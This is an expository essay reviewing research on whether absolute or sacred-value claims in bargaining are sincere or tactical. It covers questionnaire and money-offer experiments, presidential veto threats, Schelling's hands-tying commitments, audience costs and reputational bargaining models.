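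People may also not regard exaggeration as a lie. The students Lim and Baron questioned approved of overstating their opposition in about half of cases, and they would probably be less accepting of misreporting a die roll. If everybody in a planning dispute calls their objections non-negotiable, the phrase may come to mean "I object strongly," and using it that way deceives no one. The die-roll experiments exclude this possibility by design, because the payment follows automatically from the report and no listener has to interpret it.

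No one knows what share of a town truly holds a valley sacred, so researchers can't estimate exaggeration, even for the town as a whole, by comparing the number of claims with an honest baseline. They can do this for lies about dice rolls because they know each number should come up a sixth of the time.

### Veto threats by American presidents

Presidents' veto threats are evidence from negotiations with much higher stakes. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined 443 bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992, leaving out minor legislation. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them, 94 when the other party controlled at least part of Congress. Congress made no visible concession on 33 of the threatened bills, made some concessions on 63 and met all the president's objections on 10.

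Those counts understate how often threats brought concessions, because the researchers included every vetoed bill but only a sample of the signed ones. Their sampling weights imply that presidents threatened about 14% of non-minor bills, that Congress conceded something on about 90% of those, and that presidents then signed about 79%. These estimates are rough, since 11 ordinary signed bills carry more than half the sampling weight.

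Cameron and colleagues used the data to compare Matthews's model with one in which a president would incur a fixed penalty for breaking a public pledge, and so never breaks one. They estimate that in 53% of cases, presidents signed a threatened bill after Congress had met only some of their objections. This is hard to reconcile with binding pledges but fits Matthews's model well, since in his model a threat is a request for a better offer. The 33 threats that brought no concession fit neither model, though in many of those cases Congress overrode the veto or came close, so it may have had little need to concede.

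The threats may not have caused the concessions. Presidents choose which bills to threaten, and may pick those that Congress is willing to change. The sample also excludes bills that never passed, some of which may have died because of a threat. The more recent *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* counts 844 authorization bills that presidents threatened between 1985 and 2016. It challenges the view that such threats convey very little, partly because that view treats the House and Senate as a single player.

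A concession also doesn't show whether the president was bluffing, because once Congress has changed the bill, nobody finds out what he would have done with the original. The 33 bills without concessions are more revealing, and presidents vetoed all of them. Some signed bills outside the sample may be exceptions, but complete retreats seem to have been rare. Congress could test a veto threat because it was free to pass the bill and see what the president did. A committee that grants a veto to anyone who calls a value sacred gives way as soon as it hears the claim, so it never learns whether the claimant would have accepted a trade.

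## Whether absolute claims hold up when tested

Suppose a resident says that no payment could make up for the loss of the valley, and a year later she accepts one. She may have believed her claim without thinking about the cases in which she would trade. The claim may have become too hard to stand by, because if she had refused, she would have lost the valley anyway, or something else she couldn't do without. Or it may have been tactical, and she knew all along that she had a price. Her neighbours can't tell from the sale alone which explanation is right.

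They could learn more by watching what changes her answer. If she made the claim without much thought, asking her to think of exceptions should weaken it, even if nobody offers her anything. If refusing was too dangerous for her to keep to the claim, it should weaken as the danger grows and recover as the danger falls. If the claim was tactical, it should last only while holding out might bring a better offer. Psychologists have run experiments roughly like these, but they mostly asked about hypothetical acts and paid people the same whatever they answered.

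### Posturing on questionnaires

According to Baron and Leshner, the first experiment in *Protected Values* suggested that absolute answers are not mere posturing. Lim and Baron checked this differently, using their question about whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. If students were calling their opposition absolute for effect, those who did so should also be the ones who approve of exaggeration.

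In two of the three countries they were, slightly. Singaporean students approved of exaggeration 47% of the time when their opposition was absolute and 37% when it was conditional, and the American figures were 43% and 35%. In Malaysia there was almost no difference, at 66% and 65%. Malaysians approved of exaggeration more than anyone else, yet they gave absolute answers about as often as students in the other two countries. If a tolerance for exaggeration produced absolute answers, Malaysia should have had more of them. (Of the nine actions that supposedly reversed the overall pattern, Lim and Baron list only eight.)

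This is a weak check because it measures whether students find exaggeration acceptable, which can differ from whether they exaggerate. Lim and Baron also point out that sincere opponents might be more tolerant of exaggeration, because people who think a cause is morally obligatory may worry less about unfair persuasion. A link between absolute answers and approval of exaggeration would therefore be consistent with either sincerity or posturing.

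The students' other answers are somewhat more informative. When their opposition was absolute, 84% said it was wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did what they opposed, compared with 51% when it was conditional. They were also more likely to say that anyone who defended the action was just looking out for their own interests (85% against 60%). Someone could fake this pattern, but the students had little reason to, since their answers didn't affect any decision.

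So people do make absolute claims even when they have nothing to gain. But because nobody in these studies had an incentive to lie, the results can't show how many more people would make such claims if doing so earned them a veto. The students who called their opposition conditional might have answered differently at a planning hearing.

### Asking people for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that people make many absolute claims without much thought, much as someone might agree that all apples are red before remembering the green ones. They began by interviewing 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 acts. For each act, students said either that it was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits, or that great enough benefits would justify it. The students called the acts never acceptable in 57% of cases. The figure was 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins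 and 90% for a company dumping its trash in a local river.

The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each forbidden act acceptable. They could do so for 53% of their absolute answers, but they usually didn't change the answer afterwards. On average they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

Some of those students might have changed their minds simply because the interviewer seemed to want them to. A later online experiment with 63 people partly addressed this problem by adding comparisons. Everyone answered questions about eight issues twice. In between, some people tried to think of exceptions for all eight, some for four, and some for none. Among those who did this for four, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues and went from 46% to 47% on the other four. Thinking of exceptions for one issue, such as logging, does seem to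 change some minds about it, but not about other issues, such as child labour.

The individual answers show how far the effect went. There were 51 cases in which someone had given an absolute answer and then had to look for an exception:

- In 18 cases they found no exception and kept the absolute answer.
- In 17 cases they found one and gave up the absolute answer.
- In 16 cases they found one and kept the absolute answer anyway.

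The last 16 contradict themselves if we take them literally, since they describe a benefit that would justify the act and then say that no benefit could. But people often state rules without listing the exceptions. When Baron and Leshner gave another 50 people a wider choice of answers, the respondents chose "unacceptable as a general rule", with exceptions "if we are sure enough", 28% of the time. In 38% of cases they still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. Some people with a strict but not absolute rule will probably choose "never" if the only other answer on a questionnaire is "if the benefits are great enough".

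Most of the exceptions people found involved trading like for like. They would accept some deaths to prevent more deaths, or the loss of one species to save several. Baron and Leshner had already asked about trades of this kind, which may have given people the idea. Still, the pattern suggests that "no benefit could justify this" often means that no amount of money could. Someone may sincerely say this about a forest and still agree to lose a small forest to save a large one.

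### Small risks and small harms

Baron and Leshner also tested whether people with absolute objections refuse even tiny risks. They asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several wild species. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. For each combination, people rated their willingness to approve the wheat at various odds and then said whether any chance of harm would be acceptable.

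Even when the only possible harm was a stomach ache, people took an absolute position 11% of the time, usually that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all. These objections are hard to explain as deeply held moral rules and look more like hasty answers.

People also approved the wheat in many cases where they had objected absolutely. These are the approval rates when the benefit was certain:

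| Chance of harm | With an absolute objection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Some people with absolute objections still approved, whereas the middle column would contain only zeros if those objections were literally absolute. But they approved much less often than the people in the right column, who had no absolute objection and were about five times as likely to approve at a risk of 1 in 1,000. So the absolute answers reflected something real about people's priorities, even though they overstated it.

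A more charitable explanation of the 43% is that people treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as no chance at all. Baron and Leshner therefore ran another experiment in which they varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, as well as its probability. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can't explain why someone would allow one dolphin to die but not 125. People were about as sensitive to the amount of harm when they held an absolute value as when they didn't, although the experiment had only 52 participants and could have missed a moderate difference. This sensitivity conflicts with how Lim and Baron's absolute opponents answered a direct question about quantity.

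The order of the questions also mattered. For values they called absolute, people allowed the harmful action 36% of the time when they judged the actions first, but 18% when they stated their values first. Baron and Leshner find this hard to interpret, but suggest people may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had already said. If so, making an absolute claim can make someone more rigid, even if they were exaggerating at first.

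Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" seems a little too dismissive, because in the experiment with eight issues, people kept their absolute answer in 34 of the 51 cases where they had to look for exceptions. Another paper titled *Protected Values*, from Northwestern University, found that people with strong protected values about the environment made the same choices whether the researchers described the outcomes positively or negatively, while people with few protected values were easily swayed by the wording. So an absolute claim can be too broad and still reflect a more settled opinion than most people have.

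### Refusing when the alternative is worse

Absolute values are also hard to maintain when they conflict with each other. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to choose between cutting two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When people had described both programmes as protected, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either one in 66% of cases. But they were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23%, against 12% for ordinary programmes). The experiment counted a programme as protected even if people only feared that cutting it would lead down a slippery slope, so some of these values were probably not very absolute.

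Tenbrunsel and colleagues studied how people negotiate when refusing a deal would put the sacred thing itself at risk. Their 212 business students negotiated in pairs, one for the lumber company and one for the tribe, over how many of the four sacred groves the company could cut. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. Pairs with strong alternatives learned that each side put its chance of losing in court at 25%. For pairs with weak alternatives, the figure was 75%. Before meeting, half the students wrote an essay about the principles at stake, with instructions to "be as passionate as you can". The others wrote an ordinary paragraph about how they would approach the negotiation.

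With strong alternatives, 21% of the pairs who had written about their principles failed to reach a deal, compared with 4% of the other pairs. With weak alternatives, the figures were 0% and 8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tenbrunsel and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

A negotiator who cares only about the groves could still concede in one situation and stand firm in the other. If the tribe has a 75% chance of losing all four groves in court, it would lose three on average, so a deal that gives up two is an improvement. If the chance is 25%, it would lose only one on average, so the same deal would be a mistake. A change of position may therefore show only that the negotiator is trying to save as many groves as possible. It is still evidence that the negotiator isn't following a strict rule never to bargain over sacred land, because such a rule would apply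 however bad the odds in court were.

Each group also had only about 25 pairs, so 21% against 4% means roughly five failed negotiations against one. If one or two pairs had behaved differently, the effect might have disappeared. Both negotiators in a pair always had equally good alternatives, so the experiment can't show whose alternative mattered. And because the students were taking a negotiation class, they may have felt they were supposed to reach an agreement.

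A bigger problem is that the land was sacred only because the instructions said so. Tenbrunsel and colleagues gave the role of the tribe to students who cared more about the environment, which helps a little, but the students' scoring sheets assigned points to everything. The tribe's negotiator lost 800 points for letting the company clear-cut a grove and gained 400 for each educational facility the company agreed to sponsor, so two facilities exactly made up for the loss of one grove. Someone who held the land sacred would reject that scoring sheet. The experiment is better evidence about how a focus on principle affects bargaining than about whether believers will trade what they hold sacred.

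Writing about their principles did affect how negotiators saw each other. Among students with strong alternatives, those who had written about their principles rated their opponents less credible than the other students did (4.00 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale) and liked them less. This result is not encouraging if negotiators invoke principle to make a refusal more convincing.

### Offering money

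Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, gave 43 adults a chance to sell their stated values for real money. Participants first chose the statement that described them from each of 62 opposing pairs. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Coke or Pepsi drinker, while others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants learned only afterwards that they could sell an answer by signing a document with the opposite statement on it.

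For each answer, a participant could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. The participant then rolled dice for a number from 1 to 100 and, if the roll was higher than the asking price, sold the answer for the amount of the roll. Under this rule, participants did best by naming their true minimum. Suppose someone would sign a false statement for $30 but not for less. If she asks for $60, she could miss a roll of 45, which she would gladly have accepted. If she asks for $10, she may have to sign for $15.

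Participants couldn't get a higher offer by refusing, because dice set the offer, whereas someone who says "not for sale" in an ordinary negotiation may be waiting for a higher one. Participants had also chosen their statements before they knew about the auction, so they had no reason to overstate their views at that stage.

On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, though individuals ranged from 8.1% to 100%. They usually either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and asking prices in between became less common as the amounts rose. The 58.6% includes answers about soft drinks and pets, so it is not the share of sacred values that people will sell. Few people sold their answers about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children.

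The offers were also much smaller than they looked. Berns and colleagues paid participants the average across all the items, sold or not, rather than the sum of their sales, so even a roll of 100 added only about $1.60 to someone's pay. A typical refusal cost the participant less than a dollar. Many people will pass up a dollar to avoid signing something offensive, but that doesn't show whether they would pass up $10,000.

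Because asking prices were capped at $100, someone who would sign for $5,000 would have been recorded as refusing. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because asking prices became rarer as they approached $100, but that pattern describes only people whose price was below $100.

The sales are ambiguous as well. A participant who signed a statement that he was willing to kill an innocent person had sold only his signature, and everyone involved knew he had not become willing to kill. Participants sold more of their answers than they had earlier said they would for a hypothetical payment. This may not mean that people overstate their integrity, because the hypothetical question asked for a real change, such as disavowing their belief in God for the rest of their lives, and it makes sense to demand more for that than for signing a piece of paper.

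A follow-up survey of 28 participants, 6 to 14 months later, provides better evidence that the refusals were meaningful. Participants made the same choice again for 96.4% of the values they had refused to sell, and these values were more stable than the ones they had sold. They said they had decided based on right and wrong for 73.2% of the unsold values, but only 27.8% of the others.

Berns and colleagues also scanned 32 of the participants while they read the statements, before they knew about the auction. Statements about values that they later refused to sell produced more activity in two brain regions that earlier research had linked to judging right and wrong and to retrieving rules. The researchers did not find more activity in regions that process costs and benefits. This supports Baron and Spranca's view that protected values are rules about actions, although the two regions are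 also active in other kinds of thinking. The result is an average across participants, so it doesn't show that a scan could reveal whether a particular person is bluffing.

Raising the offer is a more direct way to test whether people are holding out for a better price. If they are, adding money to a deal should make them more willing to accept it. In 2007, Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this by presenting Israelis and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that required them to compromise over something they considered sacred. Adding a material incentive increased violent opposition to the compromise. Violent opposition decreased when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

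That is hard to explain if people were calling the issue sacred to get more money. It is weaker evidence against other tactical claims. The deals were hypothetical, so an angry refusal had no consequences, and someone who wanted recognition or an apology would have had good reason to react badly to an offer of cash. The effect of the symbolic concession also suggests that some opponents were willing to compromise, so a person who refuses every sum of money may still accept a different kind of trade.

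## Giving up the option to concede

People who refuse to trade for tactical reasons sometimes commit themselves to refusing. Suppose Carla would accept $150 to let a road cross the valley, but she promises her congregation that she will resign as its treasurer if she takes money for the land. If the post matters enough to her, she will turn the $150 down. It would still be false for her to say that no payment could compensate her for the road, but her refusal is no longer a bluff, and her neighbours can't expose her by offering the money.

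Hands-tying means arranging in advance to suffer a loss if one later concedes. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his 1960 book, argued that bargainers can gain by destroying their own freedom to give way. Usually each side would rather accept a poor deal than no deal, and both know it, so neither has a convincing reason to stop conceding at any particular point. A bargainer has such a reason if conceding further would be worse than getting no deal. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory that he hadn't read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it all the time.

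Suppose a landowner and a road builder have 100 to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The landowner publicly demands 60 and will lose 70 in standing if she takes less. An offer of 50 is worth 50 − 70 = −20 to her, so the builder should believe she would refuse it. If she would lose only 30, the same offer is worth 20, so she would take it and her threat to refuse would fail.

More generally, let $D$ be her demand, $K$ the penalty for accepting less, and $d$ what she gets if there is no deal. An offer of $x$ below her demand is worth $x - K$, so she will refuse all such offers if

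$$K \geq D - d$$

To defend a demand of 60, she needs a penalty of at least 60 if she would get nothing without a deal, or at least 35 if she would get 25. A penalty that is too small may not help her. If the penalty is 30 and she would get nothing without a deal, a builder who can make a final offer will offer slightly more than 30, and the penalty will take almost all of it.

### Bets, mandates and burned bridges

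In Schelling's best-known example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, because he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. If the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, she has to give in.

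The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling notes that the buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that nobody could negotiate with them all. Carla's promise to her congregation has the same advantage, since the road builder can't easily pay every member to forgive her.

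Negotiators can also rely on limits to their authority. An American official who negotiates under a law that Congress won't have time to change can truthfully tell a foreign government that no further concession is possible. An official with full discretion might have to give way on the same point. Union leaders sometimes create such a limit themselves. If they want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60, they may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. If the company then offers much less, the leaders can no longer prevent a strike.

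Some acts remove the option to concede. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and its enemy knows the army will have to fight. Carla could give her land to a trust whose deed forbids roads, and then paying her would no longer help the builder. But she also couldn't take a good offer, even one that would save the rest of the valley.

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time. If Carla makes her promise privately, the builder will offer $150 and she will have to refuse money she wanted. The builder must also be able to pay what she asks. Suppose the landowner in the earlier example could get 50 without committing, and 60 if she commits and the builder can pay that much. If the builder can't, committing leaves her with nothing. She gains on average only if the chance that the builder can pay is above 50/60, or about 83%.

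### Paying in advance and paying for retreat

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways for leaders to show that they care about an issue, which are tying their hands and sinking costs, or spending money or effort that they can't get back. Tying its hands leaves a government worse off only if it retreats, whereas it bears sunk costs, such as those of mobilizing troops, whatever happens.

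Sunk costs don't change what a person should accept later. If the landowner has spent 20 on a campaign against the road, an offer of 50 leaves her with 30 if she accepts and −20 if she refuses, so she should still accept. Her spending is informative only because someone who cared less about the land would not have spent as much. Hands-tying can be informative in the same way, but it also changes what she will do when the offer comes.

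In Fearon's model, leaders don't bluff by sending either kind of signal and then backing down. As with any costly signal, leaders who care a lot must choose one that leaders who care less would be unwilling to send. They do better on average by tying their hands, since they lose nothing if the other side gives way. But tying their hands also brings a higher risk of war, because a leader who would lose too much by backing down will fight when the other side doesn't give way.

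Leaders do sometimes make vague threats and later back down, which Fearon acknowledged was inconsistent with his model. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. When he modeled both effects, bluffing became possible. Many acts outside war also have two such effects. When Sioux tribes bought parts of Pe'Sla, they spent money in advance, and a tribal leader who later proposed selling the meadow would presumably lose support.

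So we can't safely infer that someone was sincere from their costly commitment. In Fearon's model, the landowner really will refuse, but she may be refusing because of the penalty she arranged rather than anything she believes about the land.

### Whether audiences punish retreat

Most of the research on hands-tying concerns audience costs, the penalties that voters or supporters impose on someone who backs down from a public position. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) tested for these penalties with survey experiments. Respondents who read about hypothetical crises disapproved of leaders who made threats and then backed down, and they disapproved more if the leader had escalated further first. The effect was strongest among politically active people, whose opinions leaders have the most reason to worry about.

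Respondents in several other countries react in the same way. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeats a similar American experiment in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people in each country for the main comparison. On a seven-point approval scale, respondents rated a leader who made a threat and backed down 0.66 points lower than one who never made a threat. This is a moderate effect, about a third of a standard deviation, and roughly half of the 1.36 points that Kertzer and Brutger found in the original experiment, which had a much smaller sample. The penalty was smallest in India (0.29) and largest in Germany (0.91).

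A third group of respondents read about a leader who made the threat and carried it out. The table shows approval compared with a leader who stayed out of the conflict:

| Respondents | Threatened and used force | Threatened and backed down |
|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +0.19 | −0.66 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.91 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.75 |
| United States | +0.38 | −0.64 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −0.52 |

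Israeli respondents preferred a leader who stayed out to one who fought. After a threat, they preferred fighting to backing down by 0.20 points, so the threat committed the leader to fighting, but only weakly. Nigerian respondents already preferred fighting to staying out by 1.44 points, so a leader there would have been under pressure to fight even without making a threat. Their 1.96-point preference for fighting over backing down after a threat therefore overstates how much the threat itself committed the leader. This assumes that respondents would feel the same about a leader who fought without threatening first. The +0.19 for all seven countries is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

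Whether the public objects to inconsistency itself is less clear. If so, people should also punish leaders who promise to stay out of a war and then join it. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that they did. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* describes a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021. Respondents again punished leaders who backed out of a threat, but they did not punish leaders who broke a promise to stay out. People may care about broken threats for some other reason, such as their country looking weak, or their views about broken promises may depend on current events.

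Historical evidence supports the theory much less. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for signs that leaders had feared or suffered audience costs, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it. When audience costs did appear, the public already wanted a hard line and had usually pushed the leader to make the threat.

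Their account of the Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows why the causes are hard to separate. Britain and France both claimed a position on the upper Nile, and the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to leave it no room for retreat. But the British public was already furious about the French advance, and hard-liners in the cabinet were demanding action. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible, but giving way would have hurt him politically even if the government had published nothing.

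One objection to using history in this way is that leaders who fear punishment will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the penalties could be large and still almost never appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what happened to those leaders afterwards. They also doubt that leaders want to give up the option of backing down. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied twentieth-century crises and found no threats that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. This fits the record of American presidents, who often threatened a veto and then signed the bill after Congress made a partial concession.

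Leaders can also explain a retreat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending it fighter aircraft after all. Snyder and Borghard describe a survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information. They suspect that surveys like Tomz's exaggerate the penalty because they draw respondents' attention to the broken threat, while real news coverage may not.

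The experiments are good evidence that many people dislike empty threats when someone points them out, but weaker evidence that this dislike is strong enough to change what leaders do. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. In the landowner's case, we would know that she faces some penalty for accepting 50, but not whether it is closer to 30 or to 70. All of these studies also concern military threats by national leaders, so applying them to a congregation or a planning dispute, where supporters may know the claimant personally and hear about every concession, takes some extrapolation.

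### Moral language and the price of retreat

Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle rather than a number. A union that insists on $2.07½ an hour will have trouble explaining why it couldn't accept a few cents less. If it insists that wages must rise with the cost of living, and that works out to $2.07½, it has a reason to stop there. Conceding would also make the principle harder to invoke next time.

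An absolute claim makes conceding even harder because it makes a small concession look like a complete one. Suppose the landowner's supporters penalize her by 2 for every 1 she concedes from her demand of 60. If she accepts 50, she loses 20 in standing and is left with 30, so she takes the offer. She will accept anything above 40. The penalty would have to be 11 for every 1 conceded before she would hold out for even 55. But if she has told her supporters that the land is sacred and that she needs the full 60 to protect it, they may react to her accepting 59 much as they would to her accepting 30. She then faces the fixed penalty of 70 for any concession and can hold out for the whole amount.

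The penalty is also likely to be large, given the outrage at such trades that Tetlock and colleagues describe. People who hold the land sacred should judge the landowner more harshly for selling it than for settling a wage dispute. They may punish her just for asking the builder for a price. That risk makes her refusal more believable, but it also keeps her from finding out what the builder would offer.

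The landowner can lower the penalty for retreating by finding an acceptable way to describe it. Schelling says that negotiators who want to concede need an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of what they originally promised, and that their opponents may do well to supply one. The builder might move the road 50 metres and put up a memorial, so that the landowner can say the sacred part of the valley is safe. This resembles Tetlock's finding that people often accept a forbidden trade after someone redescribes it. But if the builder can see from the start that she has such an excuse, her commitment was never as strong as it sounded. A claimant who wants to be believed therefore has some reason to define the sacred thing too precisely to be reinterpreted.

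Leaders can trap themselves by doing this well. The union officials in Schelling's example stirred up their members to get a better offer. If it turns out that the company can't pay $2, the officials may want to settle for less but lose their posts if they try. The same could happen to a government that calls a disputed province indivisible to improve its bargaining position. Land can usually be divided, placed under shared control or given up in return for compensation, but the government's citizens may now regard any of those arrangements as treason. The government's position is even harder to change if its leaders or followers come to believe the claim.

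### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose the road builder has also promised his shareholders that he will take no less than 60. The two demands add up to 120, so there is no deal, even though both would have preferred an even split. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, in a culture where a signed offer is final. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they have made incompatible demands that neither can withdraw. In Fearon's earlier work on crises, governments can go to war for the same reason, when both commit themselves before either knows how determined the other is.

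Each side has to weigh the chance of winning against the chance of deadlock. Assume that two flexible bargainers split the 100 evenly, and that a flexible bargainer gives way to one who has made a binding demand. With demands of 60, the payoffs are as follows, with the landowner's first:

| | Builder stays flexible | Builder binds himself |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
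| Landowner binds herself | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If one of them can move first and the other sees it, the first mover gets 60. If they have to choose without knowing what the other is doing, the result depends on what each expects. Let $p$ be the chance that the other side binds itself. With a demand of $D$, binding oneself is worth $D(1-p)$ on average, and staying flexible is worth $50(1-p) + (100-D)p$. The two are equal when

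$$p = \frac{D - 50}{50}$$

If each side binds itself with that probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Larger demands then have drastic effects:

| Binding demand | Chance that each side binds itself | Chance of deadlock | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last row most closely resembles a dispute in which both sides call a whole site sacred. Someone who gives way to a demand for everything gets nothing, which is no better than deadlock, so neither side has a reason to stay flexible. Even moving first doesn't help much, because a builder loses nothing by refusing a landowner's demand for 100, whereas he would lose 40 by refusing a demand for 60.

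Real commitments sometimes fail, because supporters forgive a retreat or the negotiator finds an excuse. This may encourage both sides to try committing. Suppose a side that tries demands all of the 100 being divided, and each commitment has an independent 50% chance of holding. If both try, there is a 25% chance of deadlock, which leaves both with nothing, a 50% chance that one of them gets everything, and a 25% chance that both commitments fail and they split the 100 equally. Each gets 37.5 on average. If only one tries, it gets 75 on average and the other gets 25. Each side therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, though both would get more, 50 each, if neither tried.

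Schelling mentions that negotiating in secret can prevent this. An audience can punish a retreat only if it knows both the original demand and the final terms, so two sides that fear deadlock may agree to keep the public out. Secrecy is harder to justify when the dispute is over a sacred value, because many people may hold the value and only a few of them take part in the talks. The others would have to trust their negotiators not to trade it away.

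## Imitating people who never concede

A bargainer can gain from seeming immovable without binding herself to anything, as long as some people in her position really are immovable. Abreu and Gul model this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Most bargainers in their model are ordinary people who would take a poor deal over no deal, but a few are obstinate types who demand a fixed share and never accept less. Nobody can tell which kind they are facing.

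The obstinate types can be rational, although Abreu and Gul call them irrational. Fanning and Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* (2020) describes a model by Basak in which some people find any share below a certain level worse than no deal, as someone with a sacred value might well do. Bargaining in Basak's model goes the same way as in Abreu and Gul's.

Take the landowner and the road builder again, with 100 to divide (the numbers are invented). Suppose that obstinate people on either side demand 60, while ordinary people settle for 50. A builder who hears a demand for 60 will conclude that the landowner is obstinate and take the remaining 40, since he would otherwise get nothing. So an ordinary landowner can get 60 just by asking for it. An ordinary builder can do the same, so both demand 60 and end up in a dispute.

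### How long each side holds out

Either side can end the dispute at any time by giving in and keeping 40. Suppose 10% of the people on each side are obstinate, everyone knows this, and each month of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%.

If the landowner waits another month before accepting 40, the delay costs her 0.4. If the builder gives in during that month, she gets 20 more. A 2% chance of gaining 20 is worth 0.4, so she breaks even on waiting if the chance that the builder gives in that month is 2%.

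In general, let $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ be the shares that the two parties demand, $r_i$ the rate at which party $i$ discounts the future, and $\lambda_j$ the rate at which party $j$ gives in. Party $i$ is willing either to wait or to concede when

$$r_i(1-\alpha_j) = \lambda_j(\alpha_i + \alpha_j - 1)$$

The left side is the cost of waiting for what $j$ would leave her. The right side is the chance that $j$ gives in, multiplied by what she would gain. Party $j$ must therefore concede at the rate

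$$\lambda_j = \frac{r_i(1-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j - 1}$$

If both demand 60% and have the same discount rate $r$, each gives in at a rate of $0.4r/0.2 = 2r$, or 2% a month in the example. If the builder were more likely to give in, the landowner would wait, and the builder would then have no reason to hold out. If he were less likely to give in, she would give in now.

Because only ordinary people give in, each month of holding out makes both sides look more obstinate. The landowner first thinks there is a 10% chance that the builder is obstinate. This estimate doubles about every 35 months and reaches 100% after 115. The builder's estimate of her has to reach 100% at the same time. If she became certain about him earlier, she would give in at once, and an ordinary builder expecting this would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of conceding.

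About half of all disputes end within 17 months. In 1% of them both sides are obstinate, and they never agree.

An ordinary landowner can expect only 40. She is willing to give in at the start, which would get her 40, so waiting can't be worth more to her than that. An ordinary builder can also expect only 40, so together they lose a fifth of the 100. Abreu and Gul's formula gives a loss of slightly more than $2\alpha - 1$, or 20%, because obstinate people do a little worse than ordinary ones, getting about 38.7 in this example.

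Making obstinate people rarer doesn't reduce the waste in this example. If only one person in a thousand were obstinate, an ordinary bargainer would still expect 40, and the longest disputes that ended in a deal would last 345 months instead of 115.

### When one side has more obstinate people

Now suppose that 10% of landowners are obstinate but only 1% of builders are. If both sides gave in at 2% a month from the start, a landowner who held out would look certain to be obstinate after 115 months, and a builder only after 230. An ordinary builder has to close this gap at the outset, so he usually gives in at once. Out of 100 builders, 90 accept the landowner's demand immediately. One of the remaining ten is obstinate, so a builder who is still holding out now seems as likely to be obstinate as the landowner, and the dispute continues as before.

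Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a formula for the chance that the weaker party $i$ concedes immediately, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the shares of obstinate people on each side:

$$1 - z_i z_j^{-\lambda_i/\lambda_j}$$

With equal concession rates, this becomes $1 - 0.01/0.10$, or 90%. An ordinary landowner now expects $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 40 = 58$, while an ordinary builder still expects 40.

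If 1% of builders are obstinate, the landowner's prospects depend on how many landowners are:

| Obstinate landowners | Chance that the builder gives in at once | What an ordinary landowner expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 40 |
| 2% | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 80% | 56 |
| 10% | 90% | 58 |

The landowner in the last column may hold nothing sacred herself, but she benefits if even a few other landowners do. One more sincere absolutist in every hundred landowners is worth 10 to each of the others. She therefore has a reason to make her group look more devout than it is, while the builder has a reason to publicize every sale.

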